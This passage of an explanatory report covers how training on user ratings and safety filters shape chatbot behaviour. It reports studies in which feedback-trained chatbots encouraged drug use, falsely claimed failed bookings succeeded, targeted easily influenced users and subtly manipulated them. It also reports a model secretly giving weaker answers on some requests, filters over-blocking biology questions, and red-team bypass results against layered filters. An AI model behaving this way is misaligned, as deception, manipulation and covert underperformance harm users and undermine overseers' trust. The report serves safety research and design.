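An experiment from the year before shows what might happen if a company relied much more heavily on user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the chatbot talked with these users, and the researchers then trained it to give more answers like those rated very good and fewer like those rated very bad.

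They built four settings:

- **Therapy:** users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged it.
- **Booking:** the chatbot tried to book something such as a flight, but its booking tool failed, and users could not see this.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they did it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could improve their later ratings.
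- **Politics:** users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training went on. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of harmful acts, and agreed with extreme political views.

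Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of them were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. At that rate, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would expect only one to involve an easily influenced user.

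The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked well. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in some settings the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the check. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A reviewer would find this harder to recognise as manipulation.

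These results come from old models and simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. The main experiments also trained the models on user ratings alone, whereas companies combine them with other rewards. But larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned the same kinds of behaviour, so the small size of the original model does not explain the result.

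### Limiting the weight of user ratings

The simplest remedy is to keep user ratings as one reward among several and cap their weight. Suppose a careful answer to the man who left the wedding scores 0.90 for safety and 0.60 for thumbs, while a validating answer scores 0.50 and 0.85. If thumbs carry a share w of the total weight and safety carries the rest, the totals are:

careful answer: 0.90 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w
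validating answer: 0.50 × (1 − w) + 0.85 × w

At a weight of 30%, the careful answer scores 0.81 and the validating answer scores 0.61. The scores are equal when the weight w is 0.40/0.65, or about 62%. Above that, the validating answer scores higher. A cap of 30% therefore seems to leave a comfortable margin.

However, the cap is only as reliable as the safety score. If the validating answer is subtler and scores 0.80 for safety, it wins once the weight on thumbs exceeds about 29%. If the safety score is the same for both answers, any weight on thumbs favours the validating one.

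Meta's experiment with Love reactions also suggests that a low weight limits the damage but does not eliminate it, since safety scores fell even at a weight of 0.1. (Meta used separate prompts for each reward, so this weight isn't exactly comparable to those in the example.) Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These are among the conversations where a pleasing answer can do the most harm, so a company might sensibly give ratings less weight there than in questions about spreadsheets.

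Han and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would give an answer credit for hearts only if its helpfulness score was already high. They did not test it. A similar rule requiring a safety score of at least 0.70 would reject the validating answer that scored 0.50, however much users liked it, but the subtler one, which scored 0.80, would still pass.

Shapira and colleagues target sycophancy directly by calculating the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.5 from the score of every agreeing answer would cancel the gap and hold the rate at its initial 20%, but wouldn't lower it. The developer also needs to know which of the users' beliefs are false, or the penalty would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with people who are right. Identifying false beliefs is feasible in arithmetic but much less feasible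 in a family quarrel.

Companies could drop user ratings from training and rely on hired raters and model judges. A test of Anthropic's reward model offers some evidence on this option. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to validate claims or make decisions for people, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The reward model neither favored nor avoided answers that did these things much more than random selection would, whereas users appear to like such answers.

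Models used as judges can also favour answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values that might lead a judge to do this, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model with judges told to emphasise these values, and it wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges were told to play them down. Ordinary instructions probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers chose the values most likely to encourage agreement.

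### Tests that can block a launch

No weighting will be right for every kind of conversation, so companies also need to test the finished chatbot and be willing to hold it back. In April 2025, OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Such a test has to distinguish deserved agreement from flattery. To build one, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and labelled the claims in them, for example as false, disputed or impossible to verify. A model then grades whether the chatbot failed to challenge something it should have challenged. On 299 answers that people had also judged, the model agreed with the majority 92% of the time.

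The test should include what the chatbot would know about a real user, because a company that tests only on blank accounts will probably underestimate sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points. Past conversations that revealed a user's personality also raised it, even if they were someone else's, while long impersonal text slightly lowered it. OpenAI has also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

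General tests can miss harm that a chatbot has learned to direct at particular users. Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative chatbots through standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores were often no worse than before training. When 2% of users were easily influenced, the scores did not change. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers had more success using a model to check conversations like those used in training. It detected the blatant harm in the therapy and politics settings, but often missed the subtler manipulation in the other two.

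Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also inconclusive. When the researchers had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning privately, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

A test is useful only if a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong in April 2025, but their impressions did not outweigh the results of the live test. OpenAI later promised to block launches based on "qualitative signals", which addresses this problem more directly than any new measurement would, provided that managers keep the promise when users like the new version.

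### Asking later

Another remedy is to ask users about an answer after they have had time to see its consequences. A week later, the man who left the wedding may know that the praise he got made things worse. The best available sign that this could work is that the regretful Claude users' ratings were well below average. However, these users are a small group who happened to return to the same conversation and describe what had gone wrong.

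Asking for ratings later will not help when users never realise that an answer misled them. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for people's well-being, describes users who were frightened or uncertain about what they were experiencing while the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. Such users may rate the chatbot just as highly a month later. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt increasingly understood over the three weeks rather than tiring of the flattery. A company would learn more by asking what happened after the conversation, such as whether the user had made up with his sister, than by asking again whether he liked the answer.

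Tracking whether users come back is easier than asking them questions, but rewarding return visits would have made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, because users came back more often to the sycophantic version. A long-term measure is useful only if it reflects users' interests and not just whether they return. Delayed signals are also hard to train on, because a user may have read hundreds of a chatbot's answers by the time they stop or continue using it. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual answers than heart reactions are.

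OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction heavily was therefore difficult to keep. Delayed ratings may be more practical for checking a sample of conversations, particularly those about health, money and relationships, than for rewarding every answer.

### Choosing and screening raters

Companies can also change who does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of raters and checking the resulting data for topics on which raters reward agreement with false claims. Companies can then give those ratings less weight in training. Another advantage of hired raters, Williams and colleagues point out, is that the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It therefore can't learn to exploit that person's particular weaknesses, though it can still learn tricks that work on most people.

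The raters discussed so far were sincere, but others rate in order to change the chatbot. Someone may rate insults highly for fun, or a political group may mark down every answer it dislikes. Because so few users leave ratings, a small group can have a large influence. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month on an obscure topic and users rate 0.6% of them, the rate at Cider Chat. The company would get 60 ratings a month, and a few dozen determined people could submit more than that.

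Meta faced this problem when it opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to the public in 2022. Its researchers compared ways of finding unreliable users and found that judging people on their whole record worked better than judging each contribution separately, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. Han and colleagues name a later version, BlenderBot 3x, as a forerunner of their work, but they left hostile ratings in their own data after filtering had hardly helped.

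Screening can catch a user who rates at random or a group of new accounts that all press the same button, but it doesn't stop sincere raters from rewarding flattery. It can even make that problem worse. If a company distrusts users who often disagree with the majority, and most users enjoy flattery, it will discard the ratings of the few who object. A safer check is to have staff carefully judge a sample of answers and see which users' ratings agree with theirs.

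## Building filters for prompts and answers

Even a chatbot carefully trained on carefully collected ratings will write some harmful answers, so filters have to catch them. To build a filter, the company turns its written policy into categories, gathers examples of each and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then decides what text the classifier will check and what happens when it flags something.

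### From policy to training examples

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of free filters from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Their policy has eight categories of harm, such as violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright violation, plus a ninth for prompts that try to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The filters also label every prompt or answer as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that one company might reasonably allow it and another might block it.

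People labelled some of the 1.19 million training examples, and language models generated others. To get varied prompts about explosives, the team told a model to include words such as "TNT". It also paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". Without such pairs, a classifier might learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Chatbots with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team used models without that training to produce them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and their votes closely matched people's labels on a sample.

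Few of the examples were controversial. To find more, the team trained a strict and a lenient version of the filter on half of the data and ran both on the other half. It relabelled an example as controversial if the two versions disagreed on it, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

A company that uses the filter can treat controversial content as safe or as unsafe, and this choice changes the filter's test scores a great deal. Researchers usually score filters by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the filter flags):

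F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful answers, and a filter flags 90 answers, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 89%. Its recall, the share of harmful answers it catches, is 80%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 84 out of 100. On Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard filter had an F1 score of 91.4 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. On a more permissively labelled set from OpenAI, the scores were 68.8 and 81.3, respectively. A low score may therefore mean only that the people who labelled the test followed a different policy from the filter's.

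Test sets also contain wrong labels. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham (2026) checked 3,107 apparent errors by an early version of their own filter. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test set and 18.1% to differences in policy.

Companies repeat these steps when a filter works badly. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the filter over several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then made new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter intervened about 85% less often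 on biology questions.

### Word lists, language models and probes

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words or patterns. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes one that runs in a commercial product. Each rule has two patterns, and the filter stops an answer once both have appeared in it. The filter checks each piece of text before releasing it, so the user never sees the piece that completes a forbidden combination. Checking an answer of 16,384 characters took about 30 milliseconds in total. The filter also applied its rules correctly in more than 100,000 test cases, making the same decisions as a program that reread the whole answer every time.

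However, a pattern filter misses any harmful answer that doesn't use the words on its list, and it can't take context into account. If the list contained the name of a poisonous gas, the filter would block warnings about which cleaners not to mix as well as instructions for making the gas. Frost presents the method only as a backup for other controls.

Most filters are now small language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples. They can recognise a harmful instruction in unfamiliar wording, but they need much more computing power. HaloGuard 2.0, which has 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 answers at once on one data-centre chip, so a 1,000-token answer takes up about 0.37 seconds of the chip's time.

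These filters can still react to words instead of meaning. Lenin and colleagues found false alarms on "crack" used as the name of a pastry and on "kill the lights". Filters also work less well in some languages. A version of HaloGuard for 17 languages missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English but 22.2% in Hindi.

Some filters write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which is slower still. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a reasoning filter with a slightly smaller one that gives its verdict in a single step. The single-step filter was about 150 times faster and did slightly better on answers, with an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6. The reasoning filter did better on prompts (78.7 against 75.9), mostly because of image prompts. The extra time seems hard to justify for checking answers as they appear.

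An activation probe takes far less computation than a separate filter model. As a chatbot processes text, it calculates thousands of internal numbers for every token and normally discards them. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

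The probe was also surprisingly accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It let through fewer attacks than the smaller of two language-model filters and almost as few as the larger one, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker has much less control over the model's internal numbers than over its final answer. But a probe works only on the model it was trained for, and only a company with access to that model's internals can build one.

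### What the filter reads

An input filter can stop a request before the chatbot writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. A question about how toxic a pesticide is could lead to safety advice or, several paragraphs later, to instructions for making the poison. An output filter checks the answer without the question, so it may not have enough context to determine whether "Sure, here is the recipe" refers to soup. An exchange filter checks the question and answer together.

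Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, tested the smallest Qwen3Guard filter with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the filter read only the prompt, 55.7% of bypass attempts succeeded. When it also read the complete answer, 30.3% succeeded, although it did slightly worse on one of the four types of bypass. Reading the answer also reduced the share of sensitive but harmless exchanges that the filter blocked, from 26.2% to 17.1%. With a different filter, YuFeng-XGuard, reading the answer reduced the share of successful bypass attempts only from 24.6% to 22.1%, so the benefit depends a lot on the filter.

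An input filter may have to check much more than the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a block with text that somebody else wrote.

### Filtering an answer while it appears

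Checking an answer is usually most accurate once the answer is complete, but waiting until then makes the chatbot feel slow. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 16 seconds to write an 800-token answer. If the company holds back the whole answer for checking, the user sees nothing during that time, instead of starting to read almost at once.

An ordinary filter wastes computation when it checks an unfinished answer repeatedly, because it rereads everything written so far each time. If it checks after every 32 tokens, by the end of a 1,024-token answer it has read 32 + 64 + 96 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the length of the answer. A streaming filter stores its earlier calculations and processes only the new token. It can score one token while the chatbot is working on the next, so it delays the answer only if it is slower than the chatbot.

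The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels every token and flags the answer when two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe or controversial. Requiring two prevents a single mistaken label from ending a harmless answer. At each token, HaloGuard 2.0 calculates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe, and it flags the answer if that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two consecutive tokens. With scores of 0.10, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.81, it would flag the answer at the fifth token. The single-token limit is meant to catch very short harmful answers, which may end before a second high score appears.

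#### Harmless openings

Many harmful answers begin with harmless text. An answer about cleaning products may open with a safety warning, or even a refusal, and then explain how to produce a toxic gas. If developers label every token of such an answer as harmful, the filter learns to flag ordinary openings such as "The" or "First", which also begin good answers. Developers therefore have to work out where the harm starts.

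The Qwen team automatically located the token at which each harmful answer became harmful. It cut the answer off after every token and had several models continue from there. A token counted as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model classified the text up to that point as unsafe. The second condition was necessary because models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

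*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, a filter that estimates how harmful the rest of an unfinished answer is likely to be. To train it, the researchers had models continue unfinished answers, usually 16 times each, and used the average harmfulness of the continuations as the target score. If 12 of the 16 were fully harmful and the other four harmless, the target was 0.75. StreamGuard can therefore give a high score to "To build a bomb, first you must", even though the text contains no instructions yet.

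Lenin and colleagues found that a filter can train badly when too few of the harmful answers in its training set start out harmless. In their first training set, 97.8% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. To check whether it had learned to do this, they built 332 pairs of answers. Each pair responded to a single prompt, with one answer that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. The filter flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. These results suggest that it was mostly reacting to the prompt.

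They then wrote 106,043 more answers in matched pairs, and about half of the harmful ones had a safe opening. Training on these made the filter take the answers into account but lowered its overall test scores. Averaging the parameters of the old and new filters gave the best scores, raising mean F1 from 72.8 to 83.6. However, the averaged filter is worse at detecting a change partway through an answer. In an earlier round of this work, the new filter alone caught 72.6% of such changes, while the average of the two caught 47.6%. A company that cares most about stopping harmful answers early might therefore prefer the new filter alone, despite its lower F1.

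#### Test results

These are the F1 scores of the three streaming filters on the same six public test sets of harmful and harmless answers, with each filter's number of parameters in billions.

| Test set | Qwen3Guard-Stream (8) | StreamGuard (8) | HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 85.0 | 83.3 | 96.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.6 | 69.2 | 81.7 |
| BeaverTails | 85.9 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| XSTest-Response | 87.5 | 89.9 | 85.4 |
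| Aegis 2.0 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 77.0 | 77.8 | 71.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 81.9 | 83.6 |

HaloGuard has the best average, which is impressive for a model a tenth the size of the others. But its lead comes entirely from HarmBench and SafeRLHF, and StreamGuard beats it on the other four sets. Lenin and colleagues planned their extra training data around the mistakes that earlier versions had made on these same tests. They kept the test answers out of the training data, but the scores probably still overstate HaloGuard's performance somewhat. Across all six sets, it missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones.

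Streaming lowers scores only slightly on these tests. The version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers averages 83.6, about three points more than the streaming version of the same size.

A streaming filter also has to act in time. On 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the sentence where the harm began, StreamGuard intervened before the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9% entirely. Qwen3Guard-Stream did so in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. In 91% of the examples the harm began in the first sentence, so these results are little guide to how well the filters handle answers that turn harmful late. Qwen3Guard did worse when the text included a model's reasoning as well as its answer, catching only about two thirds of the harmful cases within 128 tokens.

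By the time a streaming filter stops an answer, the user may already have seen some harmful words. If companies can't accept this for the most dangerous topics, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text. Holding back 20 tokens, at 50 tokens a second, would delay the answer by less than half a second.

Another option is to check again before blocking. In Wang and colleagues' system, when the streaming filter flags an answer, a slower check predicts how the answer will continue and reasons about whether it is harmful. The answer keeps appearing during this check, and the system stops it only if the check also finds it harmful. This matters for phrases such as "how to overdose", which may appear in advice on preventing overdoses. With the second check, the share of sensitive but harmless exchanges that the system blocked fell from 28.7% to 7.2%, while successful bypasses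 rose from 12.0% to 12.5%.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a filter that protects a widely used chatbot. Its original Constitutional Classifiers used one filter to check prompts and another to check answers as the model generated them. According to Anthropic, they cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 86% to 4.4% but increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

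Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the filters because each one checked only part of the exchange. Their methods also made the chatbot less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the large difference between the methods suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the answers.

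#### The exchange filter

Anthropic replaced the two filters with a single exchange filter, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. To compare the designs, the company paid people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. To count as a success, an answer had to contain at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards.

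| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Filter cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 28 |
| Probe plus exchange filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

The exchange filter halved the original design's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that result is based on only two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. At the original rate there would have been about four, and two or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in five. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate. The comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between rounds,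 and the filters protected different versions of Claude.

The exchange filter also took longer to break. Testers found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the original design, after an average of 27 hours each by their own account. They found only one such method against the exchange filter, and it took 100 hours.

#### The cascade

The exchange filter took 50% more computation to run than the original pair, so Anthropic put a smaller filter in front of it. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the small filter reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the large filter, which makes the decision. The small filter can be oversensitive because a false alarm only sends the exchange to the large filter.

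The small filter cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the large filter on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is:

small filter: 1/3 × 100% of exchanges = 0.333
large filter: 1 × 10% of exchanges = 0.100
total: 0.433

The cascade therefore costs less than half as much as running the large filter on everything. The small filter accounts for 0.333/0.433, or about 77%, of the total. (Anthropic's full saving was larger, a factor of 5.4, because it also switched to newer models and more efficient software.)

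Testers in Anthropic's paid programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade but no method that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find such methods, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. So the programme's failure to find a method is weak evidence that none exists.

#### The probe and the final score

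To reduce computing power further, Anthropic replaced the small filter, which used most of it, with an activation probe. The training examples had only one label for each exchange, so a probe trained in the usual way would have learned to score harmless openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the beginning of an answer as harmless even if the rest was not. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single high score would have little effect.

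In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of them to a large exchange filter. The probe uses almost no compute, so average compute use falls from 0.433 units to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. The filters now add about 1% to the compute needed to run a model like Claude Opus 4.

The large filter does not overrule the probe. The system combines their scores:

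final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

Both scores are logits, the logarithms of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe gives 2.0 (a probability of 88%) and the filter gives −1.0 (27%), the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65 (66%). Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the threshold. In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which its verdicts did not affect users, the system would have blocked 0.05% of requests.

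After about 1,700 hours of attempts, testers had found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no method that worked on all eight questions. This is the best result of the four designs, but the cascade was tested the same way and experts outside the programme later defeated it. The tests therefore can't rule out that outside experts would defeat the final system too. They also covered only weapons, and the results may not apply to subjects where the line between harmful and harmless is less clear.

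### How much several layers help

If three layers of defence each miss 10% of harmful exchanges and their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Layers are independent if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the next will also miss. In practice, some harmful exchanges are hard for every layer to catch. Suppose 10% of them are well disguised, and each layer misses 82% of those but only 2% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall (0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.02). But the share that gets past all three is 0.10 × 0.82³ + 0.90 × 0.02³, or about 5.5%, which is 55 times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers were independent. If the layers all missed exactly the same exchanges, 10% would get through, the same as with one layer.

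In OpenAI's test of its image generator, the prompt filter missed 156 of the 685 images that broke the rules, and the image filter missed 87. If their errors had been independent, about 20 images would have got past both filters (156 × 87/685). In fact 27 did, so the errors overlapped only a little. One would hope for this, since one filter checks the written request and the other checks the finished picture.

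Cunningham and colleagues also found that it helps to combine different kinds of filter. Combining their probe with a language-model filter stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two language-model filters brought only a modest gain and used more computing power. The probe's scores also matched a language-model filter's scores less closely than the two language-model filters' scores matched each other. Both results held even though Anthropic had trained the probe and the filters on similar examples.

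A filter trained on another filter's judgments is likely to share its mistakes. Kavumba and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to judge the continuations they trained StreamGuard on, so a company that ran both would probably get less protection than it would expect from their separate scores.

The layers' errors are least likely to be independent when someone is trying to get past them, because a determined attacker keeps changing a request until it passes every layer. The 0.1% figure is therefore more plausible for ordinary users' requests than for attacks. Extra layers also tend to cause more false alarms if any one of them can block an exchange.

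### What happens when a filter flags something

The simplest response is to block the exchange and show a short notice. This is safe, but a user whose question was harmless gets no answer. If the filter flags an answer partway through, the software can replace the rest with a safe ending, or remove the harmful part and have the chatbot try again. For less urgent risks, it can let the answer finish and send the conversation to a person for review. Review does not protect the user who is reading the answer, so it is better suited to finding patterns of misuse than to stopping instructions for a weapon.

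When a filter flags a request, Anthropic often hands it to a weaker model. Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions to Claude Fable 5, and the older Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about offensive hacking. A student with a harmless question usually still gets a good answer, and someone planning an attack loses access to the most capable model. Users see a notice and the name of the model that answered. If they turn off the switching, Anthropic pauses the conversation so that they can edit the message or choose another model. The weaker model has its own filters, which may also block the request.

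The right way to handle a flagged request depends on what the weaker model can do. Anthropic passes flagged hacking requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, but it doesn't switch models for biology questions sent to Opus 5.

Fable 5 originally also gave deliberately weaker answers, without telling users, when it detected requests about advanced AI development, such as building systems to train large models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document, and that researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Hiding the action may make it harder for attackers to learn what triggers the filter. But honest users may rely on a weakened answer because they can't tell it from the model's best answer. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, Anthropic soon agreed to visibly switch such requests to Opus 4.8.

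A company can also use a filter's classifications as a reward in training. When the Qwen team rewarded a small chatbot only for answers that its Qwen3Guard filter classified as safe, the chatbot learned to refuse 96.6% of the prompts in a test made up mostly of harmful requests. The team then added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. With these changes, the chatbot refused 5.3% of the prompts, and a separate filter still rated 98.1% of its answers as safe, up from 64.7% before the training.

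## Setting how strict a filter is

After training a filter, the company has to choose its threshold. On a popular chatbot, lowering the threshold usually blocks many more harmless exchanges than harmful ones, because only a tiny share of exchanges are harmful.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of which are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of those. The number of false alarms depends on what share of the 999,900 harmless exchanges it also blocks.

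| Share of harmless exchanges blocked | False alarms | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |

Even at the lower rate, which lets 99.95% of harmless exchanges through, most blocks are mistakes, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. For half of the blocks to be right, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless exchange in 10,500.

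The two percentages are the shares of real traffic that Anthropic's weapons filters blocked. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for the newest system, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 0.38% for the original one. Treating them as false-alarm rates is an assumption, because Anthropic did not publish how many of the blocked exchanges were harmful. If 400 exchanges in a million were harmful instead of 100, and a filter caught 95% of them while blocking 0.05% of all traffic, about three quarters of the exchanges it blocked would be harmful.

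The difference between the two systems is also less certain than it looks. The 0.38% represents 19 extra blocks in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it blocked 0.073% of requests. A looser threshold probably explains part of that drop, since they set the rebuilt version to block 0.1% of a public collection of chats, while the original limits allowed several times that rate.

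Harmful examples are far more common in test sets than in real traffic, which hides the problem. If one exchange in ten in a test set were harmful, 99.5% of the first filter's blocks would be right and 96.5% of the second's. A company that looked only at these figures might think the two filters were about equally good, and then get more than seven times as many complaints about the second.

False alarms are also more common on some topics than others. Anthropic found that its original filters raised the share of wrongly blocked exchanges more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Suppose 1% of the million exchanges are about chemistry and account for half of the 500 false alarms. Chemists and chemistry students would then have 2.5% of their chemistry questions wrongly blocked, 50 times the average rate.

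### Choosing the threshold

For the original filters, Anthropic first set limits on false alarms. It then tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters and kept the one that caught the most bypass attempts within those limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the filters could raise the share of blocked conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. The limits were about ten times looser for single questions and for OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

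This method controls false alarms but doesn't consider how bad a miss would be. A company can instead weigh the two errors against each other and block an exchange when:

probability of harm × cost of a miss > (1 − probability of harm) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should block any exchange with more than about a 5% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold should be about 0.1%.

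The company usually has to correct a filter's score before using it as this probability in the formula, because harmful exchanges are rarer in real traffic than in the examples used to train and check the filter. Suppose half of those examples were harmful, as were 90% of the ones that scored 0.9. In traffic where harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, a score of 0.9 would mean the odds that an exchange is harmful are 9 to 9,999, or roughly one chance in 1,100.

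Whoever sets the threshold also has to consider what changing it would gain. If a stricter setting raises the number of harmful exchanges caught from 95 to 97 and the number of false alarms from 500 to 3,800, it wrongly flags 1,650 more harmless exchanges for each extra harmful one it catches. Few people would accept that many false alarms to stop an insult, but many would accept them to stop usable instructions for spreading a lethal virus.

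Even on the subject of weapons, one harmful answer that gets past a filter is seldom enough to cause a disaster. *Constitutional Classifiers* notes that a person without training needs reliable answers at many stages. In its simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6%. But the model treats the steps as independent, and a bypass that works on one question may well work on the next.

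Failing to block a harmful answer can hurt the company too. In June 2026 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Fortune, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic said the authorities had not identified specific concerns.

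Looser thresholds make sense for subjects that come up often in medicine, teaching or fiction. Nurses ask about overdoses, history teachers about massacres and crime writers about murder. Few of these requests are harmful, and a single answer usually gives a would-be attacker little information that they couldn't find in a library.

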